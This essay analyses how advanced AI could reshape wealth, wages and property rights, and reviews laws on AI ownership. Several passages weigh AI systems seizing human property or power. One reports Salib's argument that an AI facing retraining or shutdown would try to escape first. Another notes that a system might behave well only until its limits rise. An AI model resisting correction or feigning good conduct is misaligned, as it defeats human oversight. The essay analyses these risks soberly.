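The economist Thomas Piketty argued in 2013 that inequality tends to grow because rich people save more and earn higher returns. Trammell and Patel think he was wrong about the past, because when owners added machines faster than the supply of workers grew, returns fell and wages rose. This has helped keep capital's share of income in rich countries between 20% and 40%. If robots can replace the workers, this no longer happens, and capital's share approaches 100%. The gap between those who start rich and save most and everyone else can then grow indefinitely.

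Today, someone who wastes an inheritance can get a job and rebuild some savings. Trammell and Patel argue that once nearly all income comes from capital, a family that spends its capital will almost never recover. Young people, who now build up savings from their wages, would depend on their parents to give them money and might wait until late in life to get it.

Poor countries would lose their main way of catching up. For about 75 years they have, on average, grown faster than rich ones, because imported machines and methods made their underused workers much more productive. If machines can run without those workers, investors have less reason to bring machines to poor countries. A country with oil might still attract data centers, but natural resources earn only about 5% of world income.

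Albrecht (2026) accepts in *Will AI Prove Piketty Right?* that capital's share may rise but doubts that it will reach 100%. He argues that workers' share would vanish only if machines replaced humans perfectly in every task or capital grew without limit. For capital to grow without limit, each additional machine must earn more than the return savers demand plus the value the machine loses. If savers want 3% a year and AI hardware loses 30% a year as it wears out and newer models replace it, each machine has to return more than 33% a year, no matter how many already exist. A shortage of land could push returns below that level and leave capital's share at, say, 70% or 80%.

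The 33% hurdle is easier to clear than it looks, because the new machines that make old ones obsolete also do more work per dollar. In Hanson's growth model, the economy grows by 45% a year even though hardware prices halve every two years. Albrecht's point about land is stronger, since nobody can manufacture more land on Earth.

Workers' share of income can also fall while their pay rises. If the economy grows tenfold and workers' share drops from 60% to 20%, total wages more than triple. Trammell and Patel agree that wages could be very high in absolute terms even if producing what people value no longer required human labor. But Albrecht holds the number of workers fixed and gives little attention to perfect replacement. In jobs where a copy can perfectly replace a human, competition ties the human's pay to the cost of the copy, whatever capital's share is.

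Economists and others also disagree about whether inequality among humans would matter if everyone were rich. Zvi Mowshowitz's *Dos Capital*, a survey of replies to the essay, reports Patel's view that it would be hard to justify one family owning galaxies even if ordinary people had $10 million a year. Mowshowitz would happily accept a thousand times what he has now and an end to aging, whoever owned the galaxies. He also cites the economist Tom Holden, who thinks people should care about unequal consumption rather than unequal wealth. On that view, a billionaire who reinvests everything and lives in a small apartment is no great problem, although they could still buy political influence.

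Mowshowitz also objects that Trammell and Patel overlook AI systems as owners. If the law lets AI systems own capital, he expects them to end up with all of it, since the best returns would go to AI systems directed to seek them. A commenter on the essay adds that rapid technological change creates new kinds of capital that index funds can't easily include, and that AI investors will know more about them. Both arguments concern the share of capital that humans own. A human's fund does not shrink because an AI system's fund grows faster, but the human may find it harder to buy things the AI system also wants.

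### Land, energy and materials

If land prices rise in line with total wealth, humans in the thousandfold example can buy only a hundredth as much land as before. This hurts people who have to buy or rent, but a family that owns its farm keeps the same land however high the price goes.

Keeping their land would also protect humans' share of wealth. Suppose land and other natural resources stay at 5% of all wealth, close to their present share of income, and humans own 99% of them at the start. If humans never sold any, they would still have about 5% of all wealth after the thousandfold rise. Their share can fall to 1% only if they sell at least four-fifths of these resources.

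Many owners would want to sell, because a sale would make them rich. Ordinary property taxes could push others to sell. At a tax rate of 1%, the owner of a plot that rises in value from $100,000 to $100 million would owe $1 million a year, which few families could pay without selling or renting out part of the land. If sellers spent the proceeds, they or their children might never be able to buy the land back.

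Trammell and Patel think that the share of income that goes to natural resources may stay low for a long time, but will presumably approach 100% once solar panels and robot factories fill the world. Nearly all income would then go to the owners of land and materials. Humans own almost all of these today, but very unequally. Foreigners own about half of South Africa's natural resources.

People without land could still earn a living if AI owners had a reason to hire them. Salib and Goldstein explain how this could happen even if AI systems were better at every job. In their example, Alice is a tax lawyer who bills $1,000 an hour and could do her own tax return in half an hour. She pays Betty, who is slower, $300 to do it, because Alice can earn $500 in that half hour. Betty has a *comparative advantage* because she gives up less than Alice would by doing the job.

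An AI system that can copy itself might be short of chips, though not of time in the way Alice is. Salib and Goldstein imagine one that wants only to discover prime numbers. It could use a chip to control a repair robot, but it couldn't use that chip to find primes during the repairs. It might therefore hire a human to look after its servers and pay with something it can produce easily, such as a vaccine formula. Humans don't need AI chips to live, so the AI system can discover more primes by hiring them.

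If energy is the scarce resource instead, the arrangement fails, because humans also need energy to live and the AI system can do the repairs with less of it. Salib and Goldstein expect such an AI system to want to seize the world's power supply. If property law holds, it has to buy the power. Humans who own power plants become rich, while those with only their labor to sell may not earn enough for food and heating.

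A shortage of chips may protect human workers only until new factories relieve it and energy becomes the limit. As chips become plentiful, the prime-number system gives up less by using a chip for repairs, so it will pay a human less to do them. Human wages would last longer if companies could keep expanding the energy supply, for example with solar power in space, without raising the price of food or housing.

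### Work that people want from a human

Some customers will pay extra for a human to do the work. Athletics, for example, has survived even though a machine can run faster than any sprinter. Salib and Goldstein also point out that if AI systems have more valuable things to do, humans may be unable to afford them and will hire one another instead, as they do now. More speculatively, they suggest that AI systems trained on human writing could come to prefer humans for certain tasks.

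If only humans buy the services that only other humans can provide, total pay for those services depends on how much human owners spend. Suppose humans receive $10 trillion a year from investments, and everyone, including the service workers, spends all their income and uses 20% of it to buy these services. Total human wages *W* are then 20% of total human spending, which is $10 trillion + *W*, so *W* is $2.5 trillion.

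If human investors saved more to keep up with AI owners, those wages would fall. Total wages would drop to $625 billion if the investors reinvested three-quarters of their investment income and spent the rest. Saving more would protect the human share of wealth but hurt humans who own nothing, at least until the owners started spending the proceeds.

People may spend a larger share of their income on human services as other things become cheaper. During the 20th century, farming and manufacturing became much more productive and shrank as a share of the economy, while services that still needed a lot of labor grew. Economists call this a *Baumol effect*. If human services rose from 20% to 50% of spending in the example, and owners again spent everything, wages would rise from $2.5 trillion to $10 trillion.

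Trammell and Patel doubt that such jobs would prevent full automation in the economic sense. Human musicians and athletes could keep performing, but their share of income would stay small if people found the machine-made alternative good enough that they didn't shift their spending toward human work. The price difference would also grow. A customer who prefers a human tutor at $50 an hour to an AI tutor at $40 may choose the AI tutor when it costs 40 cents.

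Some of what people would buy with extra wealth wouldn't create jobs. According to Mowshowitz, Tyler Cowen expects spending on health care and desirable homes to rise. More health care could mean more jobs for nurses if patients still want human ones, but a higher price for a house by the sea goes mainly to whoever owns the land.

### Which assumptions decide the outcome

How well humans with savings do depends largely on how much of their budget they spend on things that become scarce. In the thousandfold example, their wealth grows tenfold. If other prices stay the same and people always divide their budgets in the same proportions, they can live better than before as long as they spend less than about a third of their budget on land and things that rise in price with it. If copies make everything else ten times cheaper, that limit rises to about half.

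American households spend about a third of their budgets on housing, but much of that pays for buildings and utilities rather than land. Energy could matter more than land because producing almost anything requires it. If factories can keep adding cheap power, energy will behave more like cars in the opening table than like land, and Barnett's argument will look much stronger.

What happens to people without savings depends mainly on whether they can acquire capital before AI copies push wages down. If they can't, they will need customers who still want a human, or someone willing to support them. Faster growth will help them only if some of the added wealth reaches them in one of these ways.

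The human share of wealth matters most when humans and AI owners bid for something whose supply is fixed. In the example, human wealth grows tenfold while AI wealth grows 99,000-fold, so a family that is ten times richer could still be outbid for a seaside house by a buyer who wants the site for a data center.

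## Whether human property would stay protected

A deed protects a landowner only as long as police and courts enforce it. If AI owners held 99% of wealth and did nearly all the work, including most police work, humans could not force anyone to honor their deeds. Human property would be safe only if AI owners had their own reasons to leave it alone.

*The case for AI property rights*, by Guive Assadi, argues that human property would stay protected. Assadi is chief of staff at Mechanize, a company that sells training environments to AI developers, and last edited the essay in January 2026. People work and invest because they expect to keep the proceeds. If one group has everything taken from it, members of other groups worry that they are next. They then work and invest less, which leaves less for anyone to buy, including those who took the property. AI systems that owned property would suffer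 from this too, so the essay concludes that they would leave human owners alone, including those who do no work and live on their investments.

Assadi's main example is Alaska, where non-federal property is worth roughly $1 trillion. The other 49 states could amend the Constitution to take it, and they would easily win a civil war over it. Assadi thinks they don't mainly because afterward nobody in the country could trust that their own property was safe, though concern for Alaskans is also part of the reason.

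Assadi cites War Communism as evidence. Between 1918 and 1921, the Bolsheviks nationalized Russian industry without compensation, requisitioned farm produce and eliminated private trade. In AXRP's *Guive Assadi on AI Property Rights*, a podcast interview with Daniel Filan, he said that industrial output fell by 80%, urban wages by about two-thirds and the grain harvest by 40%. Lenin reversed course within a few years.

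A civil war was also under way, so these figures overstate the effect of the policy. The bigger problem is that the Bolsheviks took property from people who were using it to produce things. Peasants who expect to lose their grain plant less, but a human who only collects dividends has no work to withdraw. Assadi must also claim that AI workers would become afraid when idle humans lost their property.

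### Short people and tall people

Hanson made a similar argument in 1994, when he considered whether uploads might seize power. "What if short people revolt tonight, and kill all the tall people?" he asked. Many groups could take over a society if their members could coordinate, but they rarely try. Short people know that the killing might spread to other groups, such as blond people, and they have close friends who are tall.

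Hanson noted that violence is more common between groups that live apart, such as neighboring nations, or slaves and their owners. He therefore recommended letting uploads live and work among ordinary people and borrow from the same institutions. He warned against treating them as property or taxing them especially heavily.

Hanson, in *Let’s Not Kill All The Lawyers*, later applied the argument to retirees, who own a lot and produce little. Workers could agree to take everything retirees have, but organizing this would be hard, and doing it once would make it easier to do to someone else. A well-integrated group would also hear of the plan early and could suggest a different victim. Hanson saw no more reason for robots to exterminate humans than for people today to exterminate retirees, as long as the robots gained power gradually and respected the law at each step.

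A commenter replied that genocide has not been rare in the past 200 years. Retirees are also an unusually favorable example, because they are the workers' parents and most workers expect to retire. Assadi doesn't want to rely on this example much, since humans have special norms about old people.

Some evidence suggests that economic integration reduces conflict. Salib and Goldstein cite research that found less religious conflict today in Indian cities where Hindus and Muslims historically traded with each other. They also cite an experiment in which Israelis who got the chance to trade Israeli and Palestinian stocks became more likely to vote for peace. But both findings concern people who had something to gain from each other.

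Salib and Goldstein's case for AI property rights depends on such gains. In their model, whichever side attacks first gets 5,000, and each round of trade brings each side 3. After 1,667 rounds, trade has brought each side more than attacking first would have. They leave out discounting and say including it would generally just mean more rounds. But if each round's gain is worth at least 0.06% less than the one before, the total never exceeds 5,000. With one round a day, that happens if a side values a gain a year away at least 20% less than the same gain today.

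The model also requires that nobody knows which round will be the last. Salib and Goldstein accept that their proposal would stop protecting humans once human work lost its value to AI systems. Assadi's argument is meant to hold even then.

### Other rules AI owners might adopt

AI owners could respect one another's property without respecting everyone's. Assadi considers three narrower rules and rejects each of them.

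In one scenario, a single superintelligent system would own all property and have no other owners to reassure. That requires one system to pull far ahead of everyone else, probably by improving its own software. Whether improvement speeds up depends on *r*, the number of times software efficiency doubles for each doubling of cumulative research effort. Progress accelerates if *r* is above 1 and slows down if it is below 1. Assadi thinks recent values of *r* are about as likely to be above 1 as below it. But he puts the chance of an explosion in software progress at only 5% to 10%, because developers would have to rely on a fixed stock of chips while it happened.

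A second rule would protect only owners with superhuman skill at coordination. Assadi doubts that AI systems will coordinate well enough to do without property rights. Even rational parties can fail to reach a deal if they can't reveal their strength without giving away an advantage, or can't bind their future selves. They might jointly build a "treaty bot", an AI system that enforces their agreement, but one of them could hide a back door in it.

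Assadi adds that differences in sophistication don't usually lead to theft. Amazon is far better organized than a man selling ice cream on the beach, yet it doesn't take his cart. This comparison leaves out the police, who would stop Amazon if it tried. If AI owners controlled the police, the ice cream seller's position would be much weaker.

The remaining rule would protect only AI systems. Assadi replies that most divisions within a population don't lead to war, and that future coalitions may well include both humans and AI systems. He thinks humans would make the division more dangerous by denying AI systems rights. After the slave revolt in Haiti, for example, Jean-Jacques Dessalines ordered the killing of the French there in 1804. *Against Coercion* adds that AI systems would value legal rights as protection against each other, which gives them a reason to support the legal system even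 if they have nothing to fear from humans.

### Taking only from the idle

Filan proposed a different line in the AXRP interview. AI owners could take property from those who produce nothing and leave everyone else alone. Workers would have no reason to stop working, because their property would be safe.

Assadi answered that AI workers won't stay on that side forever. He imagined three kinds of AI system, with A the weakest and C the strongest. Type A may do useful work today, but better systems will eventually replace it, leaving it in the same position as humans, with savings and no job. It therefore has reason to oppose a rule that idle owners lose their property. The same applies to B and C as long as AI progress continues.

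Filan pointed out that people who expect AI systems to become more powerful than humans have a similar reason to treat weaker creatures well, yet most people who work on AI risk still eat meat. Assadi replied that animals don't respect such a rule themselves and that most humans have never considered the parallel, though he said he might go back to being vegetarian. The example suggests that fear of someday being treated the same way may not change behavior much, even among people who understand the argument.

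The more humans own, the more AI owners must fear setting a precedent for seizure if that fear is to protect human property. Suppose AI owners could take all human property at no cost and divide it in proportion to what they already have. If humans hold a fraction *h* of all wealth, this multiplies each AI owner's wealth by 1/(1 − *h*). If the precedent also creates a chance *q* that the owner later loses everything, its expected wealth is (1 − *q*)/(1 − *h*) times what it was. An owner that cares only about expected wealth therefore leaves human property alone if *q* is greater than *h*.

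When humans hold 1% of all wealth, a 2% chance of being the next target is enough to deter AI owners from taking human property. When humans hold half, that chance must be above 50%. Fighting costs and lost investment would strengthen the case for peace, but this calculation suggests that the most dangerous time is when AI owners are already strong enough to take human property and humans still own a lot of it, rather than later, when humans have become marginal.

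### Owners that can upgrade themselves

An AI system has less reason to fear being replaced if its replacement shares its goals and inherits its property. An old system that wants a disease cured could give its savings to a better researcher and shut down, so the property would never belong to an idle owner. A system that wants to keep existing would still have reason to fear replacement.

Assadi considered whether upgrades could keep AI systems from becoming obsolete, and asked why humans couldn't be upgraded too. Emulated humans might be upgradable, but Filan pointed out that engineers can design AI systems for easy upgrading, whereas the human brain wasn't designed for it. Assadi's argument doesn't depend on upgrading humans, which offers little protection to people with ordinary brains.

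A lineage that upgrades itself can still lose to a rival, however, if another developer releases a model so much better that no amount of retraining lets the lineage catch up. If the lineage thinks there is a 5% chance of this, and expects idle owners to lose everything under the new rule, that risk is enough to protect humans who own 1% of all wealth but not humans who own 10%.

Some lineages might be far enough ahead to take human property without worrying about how weaker ones would react. Filan and Assadi discussed a case in which the best AI systems do 60% of all work, weaker ones do 40% and humans do none. Assadi thought the weaker systems might strike or demand higher pay if they saw the strongest take human property. Filan replied that the strongest could kill the weaker systems and run copies of themselves on the captured hardware. Conquerors of Alaska could take its land but couldn't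 quickly populate it with copies of themselves.

Assadi answered that the weaker systems could threaten to destroy their own computers, which are easier to wreck than land. Assadi added that if small models are best suited to simple, repetitive jobs, the victors would only have to build more small models. Filan expected owners to guard valuable computers better, and neither thought the question was settled.

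A lineage whose copies share the same goals also has little need for property rules among its members. If it owned enough power plants and chip factories to supply itself, a collapse in other owners' confidence would do it little harm. Assadi's argument fails in the same way if the most patient lineage ends up with nearly all capital, as in Becker's model, because few other owners would be left to lose confidence.

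This is close to the single superintelligent system that Assadi thinks unlikely, except that a lineage could reach that position slowly, by saving and copying. Salib and Goldstein see a similar danger and would not give AI systems a right to reproduce, because large numbers of copies that coordinate easily could lose their incentive to keep the peace.

Having many AI owners carries a different risk, which is that any one of them might try to take human property. Filan suggested that each AI system might have a 0.5% chance of trying, and that one success would weaken property rights for everyone. If 100 systems decide independently, the chance that at least one tries is 39%. A hundred copies of one model would probably decide alike, so the chance that any of them tries is lower, but if one does, the rest may join in. Assadi found this somewhat concerning, though he thought AI systems might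 police each other.

Assadi puts the risk of human extinction, enslavement or something similar at 5% to 10% if AI systems get property rights, and perhaps twice that if they don't. These are rough guesses, and they don't cover smaller losses. He expects wars and revolutions to continue, with some people losing their property.

### Conquests

Assadi argues that total expropriation has been rarer than people think. After conquering Mexico, Spain made the Aztec royal family nobles. The rulers of Hyderabad kept their lands throughout British rule in India and lost them only in 1948. He also told AXRP that the Mongols planned to kill the people of conquered China and turn the country into pasture, until the adviser Yelü Chucai persuaded them to tax it instead.

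These conquerors had a use for the people they spared. Local nobles helped them govern, and living farmers paid taxes. The cases therefore fit Salib and Goldstein's argument better than Assadi's, which has to hold even for people who are no use to anyone.

The Cherokees are a harder case. Many of them had adopted modern farming and a government like that of the United States, with which they had treaties. Settlers took their land anyway, and Andrew Jackson's administration forced them west. Assadi argues that this was irrational even from the American point of view, because tribes farther west learned not to trust American promises and fought harder. But white Americans went on buying land and building railroads, evidently without concluding that their own farms would be next. The argument for protection depends on owners drawing that conclusion.

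Assadi offers Tasmania as an exception, calling it the most plausible example of total expropriation that benefited those who carried it out. Rising seas had cut the island off from Australia about 12,000 years ago, and its small population had gradually lost much of its technology. When Europeans arrived around 1800, they found no central authority to negotiate with. The Europeans killed many Tasmanians and sent most of the survivors to a penal settlement, where they gradually died. Some people today descend from Tasmanian women who lived with seal hunters.

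The lessons he draws from it are that the gap in technology was enormous and that the two peoples had never shared a system of property. AI systems that worked alongside humans from the beginning would share one with them, even if the gap in technology later grew as wide.

Sharing a legal system did not protect Portugal's merchants of Jewish descent. Salib and Goldstein quote the historian Pieter Emmer, who explains that the Inquisition singled out rich merchants and took all their assets. Foreign merchants became reluctant to trade with the Portuguese because they couldn't recover their loans once the Inquisition had jailed a borrower. Assadi predicts this kind of damage, but it fell on the whole country while the Inquisition kept the money. An AI that owns property might also seize human assets if it could keep the gains while others bore most of the damage.

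### Losing property lawfully

Property can change hands under threat without a war. Thomas Jefferson's plan for Native Americans, as Assadi describes it, was to teach them modern farming so that they would need perhaps a tenth of their land, and then pressure them into selling the rest. Assadi considers this economically rational but unjust.

Salib and Goldstein's work on bargaining shows how far such pressure could go. In one of their examples, a war would destroy 20% of all resources and each side has an even chance of winning, so each expects to end up with 40%. If the AI side has a 95% chance of winning, it expects 76% and humans expect 4%. Both sides would then prefer any peaceful deal that leaves humans between 4% and 24% to fighting, so humans who started with half of everything could agree to give up most of it.

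A tax could have the same effect with less disruption. Suppose a family's house stands on land that a data center operator would rent for $200,000 a year. A tax of 90% of the land's rental value would cost the owner $180,000 a year. If the operator owned the land, it could pay this out of revenue, but a family with an income of $70,000 would have to sell. Economists have long favored land taxes because they do little to discourage production. For the same reason, a heavy land tax wouldn't cause a collapse like the one that followed War Communism, so AI owners would have less to fear from it.

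Obsolete AI owners, like the family, have property and no wages, but their interests differ, so they may not be the family's allies. An AI system can sell its land, store its weights and memory for very little, and wait until it finds a better use for its money. Humans need food in the meantime. This difference weakens Assadi's reply to Filan.

AI owners have more reason to oppose a tax on all wealth. A 10% annual tax would take the entire return on a fund that earns 10% a year, whether a human or an AI system owned it. Humans would be in more danger if the tax exempted property that its owner actively used in production, because it would then treat idle and working owners differently, which is the distinction Filan draws.

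If each copy had a vote, AI property owners could pass such taxes themselves. If the hardware for each copy cost $50,000, matching a million human voters would cost $50 billion. Outvoting them would be profitable if they owned more than $50,000 each on average and the taxes took all of it. The copies could also work after the election, which would offset some of the cost.

Salib and Goldstein note that foreigners and foreign companies often own property in countries where they can't vote. Few governments tax them so heavily that their property rights become worthless, because this would destroy the benefits of dealing with them. Salib and Goldstein offer this as a reason why AI systems might be safe without the vote. It is less reassuring for humans in the minority if they no longer have anything to offer the majority.

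### States that no longer need human workers

Humans could also lose their protection without anyone planning to take it away. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that governments and markets serve people because people deliberately steer them, by voting and by choosing what to buy, and because both depend on human work. In the United States, workers' pay equals about 60% of national output, and consumer spending equals about 70%.

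If AI systems replace human workers, that dependence disappears. A state that gets most of its revenue from taxes on AI profits has little incentive to represent its citizens. Companies that profit from automation can use their growing wealth to influence laws, and favorable laws make them even richer. Firms and governments that keep humans in charge may lose out to those that don't.

Kulveit and colleagues distinguish two outcomes. In *relative disempowerment*, humans stay rich but have less and less say over what the economy produces. In *absolute disempowerment*, humans struggle to afford necessities while the economy as a whole prospers. Kulveit and colleagues note that governments have seized property and revoked rights throughout history, but that these governments needed people and tended to collapse if they failed to meet people's basic needs. A state run by AI systems might not depend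 on people in this way.

Assadi's argument gives little reason to expect protection here, because it relies on other owners noticing a theft and becoming alarmed. A government could cut pensions one year, raise land taxes a few years later and then let cases pile up in its small claims courts, and no single step would look like an attack on property.

Oil states are a rough comparison, since they too can raise money without taxing much human work. The Gulf monarchies give their citizens generous benefits but little political power. Norway was a democracy before it found oil and has remained one, with secure property rights, so institutions that are already strong may survive when the state no longer relies on taxing human work. But unlike a fully automated state, all these countries still need people to run their ministries, police and armies.

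*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) points out that accounts like this one assume that AI keeps progressing without interruption while humans slowly lose influence. That assumption may not hold, because people who are losing their incomes can still vote, strike and block new data centers for as long as the economy needs them, and might slow the process before it is complete.

Arbel and colleagues expect humans to keep the power to vote and regulate AI if AI systems operate through human-owned A-corps. They suggest using that power to redistribute money to people who lose their jobs to automation. This arrangement answers the worry about voting rules that count copies, but not the worry that officials will stop caring what human voters want. Kulveit and colleagues say nobody has a concrete, plausible plan for preventing gradual disempowerment.

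### Economic forecasts that assume secure property

Kulveit made a related complaint about economists in *Post-AGI economics as if nothing ever happens* (2026). Most economic models assume well-defined, enforced property rights. But owning something, he writes, often means having a row in a database kept by a state or company. The row has value only if the state is able and willing to enforce it, so assuming stable property also means assuming something about who holds power.

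Copying makes two other standard assumptions doubtful. Models of competition rely on being able to count the competitors, which is hard when one AI system can run as many copies or merge with another. Comparative advantage may not help human workers much if starting another copy of an AI system costs thousands of times less than the minimum wage.

Kulveit imagines an analysis that depends on ten such assumptions, each 60% likely to be right. If the assumptions are independent, the chance that all ten hold is only 0.6%. But the assumptions of honest courts, obedient police and responsive legislatures probably hold or fail together, so the real chance could be much higher.

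Some economists who commented on *Post-AGI economics as if nothing ever happens* agreed with Kulveit. One wrote that journals prefer small changes to familiar models, which makes unusual work on advanced AI very hard to publish. Another commenter was disappointed not to find clear examples of models whose conclusions fail. Forecasts of explosive growth, or of a falling share of income for human workers, don't seem to depend on whether AI systems are also consumers.

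Kulveit named Trammell and Patel's essay as one of his targets, but his criticism applies to only some of its predictions. Workers' share of income could fall, as Trammell and Patel predict, even if courts stopped protecting human property. Their predictions about which families will be rich depend on that protection, because an index fund pays its human owners only if whoever controls the accounts decides to keep paying them.

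## Rules proposed for owners that can copy themselves

Four US states have adopted the simplest rule, a ban on AI systems owning property. If only humans and their companies can own things, nobody has to decide what a copy inherits, and no AI system can build a fortune by saving more than humans do. Other proposals would let AI systems own property but restrict when they get that right, how they copy themselves or how much they keep.

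### No ownership

The Idaho Legislature's *House Bill 720* (2022) denied personhood to AI, environmental elements, nonhuman animals and inanimate objects. The resulting section of the Idaho Code, *Personhood Status* (2026), preserves the status of companies and other bodies the state already recognized. In 2023, the North Dakota Legislative Assembly's *House Bill No. 1361* excluded the same four categories from the state's legal definition of "person".

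Utah's broader law, *Legal personhood restricted* (Utah Legislature, 2024), bars governmental entities from granting or recognizing legal personhood in AI, land, weather or astronomical objects. The Utah Legislature (2024) defines legal personhood to include the rights of companies as well as those of individuals, so a court could not treat an AI system as a kind of corporation either. The Nonhuman Rights Project's *Complaint for Declaratory Relief* (2025) challenges the law as vague and unconstitutional.

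Tennessee followed in April 2026. According to FastDemocracy's *HB 849*, a bill-tracking page, "person" in the Tennessee Code no longer includes AI, algorithms, software, computer hardware or any type of machine.

These provisions prevent AI ownership without mentioning it, because only a legal person can own things. The Ohio General Assembly's *H. B. No. 469* would explicitly ban AI systems from owning or controlling real estate, intellectual property, financial accounts or digital assets. Whatever an AI system generated would belong to "the person responsible for the AI system's development, deployment, or operation". If one company trains the AI lawyer, a law firm deploys it and a cloud provider operates it, that phrase could describe any of the three. The bill doesn't specify which of them would get the AI lawyer's fees, though a contract between them could.

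The Ohio House of Representatives' *Technology and Innovation* committee page lists three hearings on Ohio's bill and no vote, and the bill lapses if it doesn't pass before the 2025–2026 session ends. Oklahoma's House passed a personhood ban 94 to 2, but the bill stalled in the Senate, according to HPPR's *Oklahoma holding back on AI regulations amid Trump's order* (2026). The Missouri House of Representatives' *HB 1746* proposed to declare AI systems non-sentient and deny them personhood. In Kentucky, a lawmaker announced a bill in September that would deny AI personhood and stop people from using AI to avoid criminal liability, according to James (2026), in *Proposed Kentucky law would ensure AI isn't considered a 'person'*.

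A later legislature can repeal an ordinary statute, so The Regulatory Review's *Legislating AI Consciousness Without an Exit* (2026) goes too far in objecting that every such law closes the question permanently. AI Frontiers' *It's Too Early to Ban AI Personhood* (2026) makes the more careful point that such laws can be hard to undo. According to the article, their main immediate effect is on judges, who might otherwise have recognized AI personhood on their own.

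A ban on AI ownership changes who can save the proceeds of an AI lawyer's work. Humans keep all the wealth, though most of it belongs to people who own shares. The ban doesn't stop copying or keep wages from falling, since neither depends on who owns the AI lawyer.

The obvious way around the ban is a company that an AI system runs and a human nominally owns. AI Frontiers notes that the exclusion laws don't address such companies. Ohio's bill is meant to address them by voiding any appointment of an AI system as an officer, director or manager. But a human director could sign whatever the AI system recommended, and it would be hard to prove that the human had stopped making the decisions.

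If Salib and Goldstein are right that property rights make conflict less likely, banning AI systems from owning property would harm humans. It would also harm the AI systems, if they have interests that matter. AI Frontiers adds that when an autonomous system causes harm, it may be hard to show that any particular human was at fault. The Ohio bill addresses this by making the owner or user responsible for the harm even if someone misused the system.

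Voters seem to favor a ban. *Should AIs be people too?* (Brakel, 2026) cites a June 2026 poll in which 77% of registered US voters said AI should always be a tool under human control, and 11% said advanced systems should eventually be eligible for legal rights or personhood.

### Ownership after a delay

A legislature could instead withhold property rights until people are confident about an AI system's goals. AI Frontiers warns that a rogue AI system could use property and contracts to gain power, but adds that a sufficiently powerful one might do so without any legal status. A very weak system couldn't do much harm with money, so the case for waiting is strongest for moderately powerful systems.

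Suppose a war would destroy 20% of all resources and the winner would take the rest. An AI system with a 5% chance of winning can expect to get 4% of the original resources from a war, so it prefers peace if peace gives it 10%. Now suppose it gets property rights, spends ten years buying hardware and making copies, and raises its chance of winning to 50%. It can now expect to get 40% from a war. If its share under peace has grown only to 20%, property rights have led it to prefer war.

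Salib's argument also concerns systems in the middle, but he draws the opposite conclusion. He told Filan that it applies to systems that are strong enough to threaten humans but still have something to fear from a fight. While such a system is property, its owner will want to retrain it or switch it off if its goals turn out to be wrong. Either would leave the system with almost nothing it wants, so it has a reason to escape first. Waiting for confidence about a system's goals prolongs this situation for the systems most likely to resist.

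The two arguments differ on whether an AI system's gains from trade grow faster than its chance of winning a war. Nobody has measured either. A cautious legislature might start by giving AI systems a right to hold small sums and raise the limit over time, but that would give a system with bad goals a reason to behave well until the limit was high.

Copying makes a mistaken approval more serious. If examiners wrongly approve one AI system, it can make 10,000 copies with the same fault. Testing the copies would not help much, because they would probably pass for the same reason the original did.

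Delay also makes the right less valuable, because an AI lawyer that gets it only after wages have fallen to subsistence has no pay left over to save. A delay of a few years could therefore keep AI owners' share of wealth small for a very long time, even if the law treated them exactly like humans afterward.

### Companies that AI runs and humans own

The A-corp is one version of this idea, and Delaware is considering another. A draft bill, the Delaware General Assembly's *An Act to Amend Title 6 of the Delaware Code* (2026), would create an "artificial intelligence company", or AIC, managed by an AI agent. An AIC could hold property, take on debts and sue in its own name at the agent's direction (Fortune, 2026). Supporters expect lawmakers to introduce the bill in 2027.

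Each AIC would have a single owner, either a human or a company formed in Delaware. The owner would need approval for each use of AI it wanted to test, and would have to swear that it could terminate the agent. The testing program would last 30 months.

This proposal mainly affects saving. The company can accumulate money, but the money ultimately belongs to its human owners, who can withdraw it. If an AI manager reinvests everything for a century, the wealth goes to those owners rather than to the AI. As in an A-corp, debts stay with the company no matter how many copies of the AI work for it.

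The draft would limit how thinly a fortune can be divided among companies. Every AIC would have to hold a minimum amount of cash, set by the Secretary of State, and its assets would have to exceed its debts, including possible future ones, by at least that amount. If the minimum were $100,000, a lineage that managed $1,000,000 could divide it among at most ten companies instead of a hundred. An accident that caused $500,000 of harm could still cost one company only its own $100,000. According to Fortune, an owner that fails to capitalize its company loses protection from the company's debts. If that means owners have to add money after an accident, they could lose far more than they invested, and few people might want to own an AIC.

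Under the draft, an AIC also may not own another AIC. The clause does not mention an AIC that owns an ordinary Delaware company that owns a second AIC. The committee that approves applications could refuse such an arrangement if it noticed.

In *The Rights Monster*, Hoel and Aguirre (2026) argue that AI-run companies would give AI systems corporate rights in practice, and that almost any rights for AI are a slippery slope toward humans losing control. They would require natural persons to control AI systems. Brakel also worries that a firm could set up an AI entity to take risks the firm would not take itself, and let the entity fail. A minimum capital rule shifts some of the cost of such failures from accident victims to owners, and to customers, who pay higher prices as a result.

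### A minimum endowment for each copy

If AI systems can own property, the law could require them to give each copy they make some money to start with. This rule would address dilution. It would protect copies from starting out destitute and the public from having to support them.

Suppose every copy must start with $100,000 in safe bonds that pay 4% a year, when other investments pay 10%. The money still belongs to the lineage, so the yearly cost is only the return it gives up, which is 6% of $100,000, or $6,000. In general, a required endowment *E* in safe assets that return *r*ₛ changes the copying condition to

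*w* > *c* + *P*(*r* + *d*) + *E*(*r* − *r*ₛ).

The wage floor for the AI lawyer rises from $20,000 to $26,000. Clients who spend $100 million a year then employ about 3,850 copies of it instead of 5,000. Clients bear the cost, and human lawyers gain a little because the copies they compete with cost more.

The rule also slows the initial boom. Without the endowment, a lineage earning a wage of $100,000 per member needs a little over six months to earn enough to buy one more machine for each member. With the endowment, each copy costs $150,000 up front, which takes more than a year and a half to earn. Rich lineages would find this much easier than poor ones.

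A lineage could evade the rule by reusing the same $100,000. The original could give it to the first copy, which would give it to the second the next day, and so on until ten copies had each started with $100,000. Lending the endowment to each copy would have the same effect. To prevent this, the law could require the money to be held in a trust that pays only for the copy's own power and hardware. If those cost $20,000 a year, $100,000 would support a copy with no earnings for five years.

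### Licenses and quotas

A quota directly limits the number of copies. Suppose the government lets 1,500 AI lawyers compete with 1,000 human ones. Clients then split their $100 million among 2,500 lawyers, who get $40,000 each. Running an AI lawyer costs $20,000 a year, so a permit to run one is worth the remaining $20,000. If the government auctions the permits every year, it collects $30 million. If it gives them to the first lineage that applies, that lineage collects the $30 million instead.

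A tax of $20,000 a year on each copy would at first have the same result as the quota. If hardware prices then halve, the wage stays at $40,000 under the quota and the value of a permit rises to $27,500. Under the tax, the wage falls to $32,500 and the number of AI lawyers rises to about 2,080. A quota therefore protects human wages better, but a tax lets clients share the gains from technical progress.

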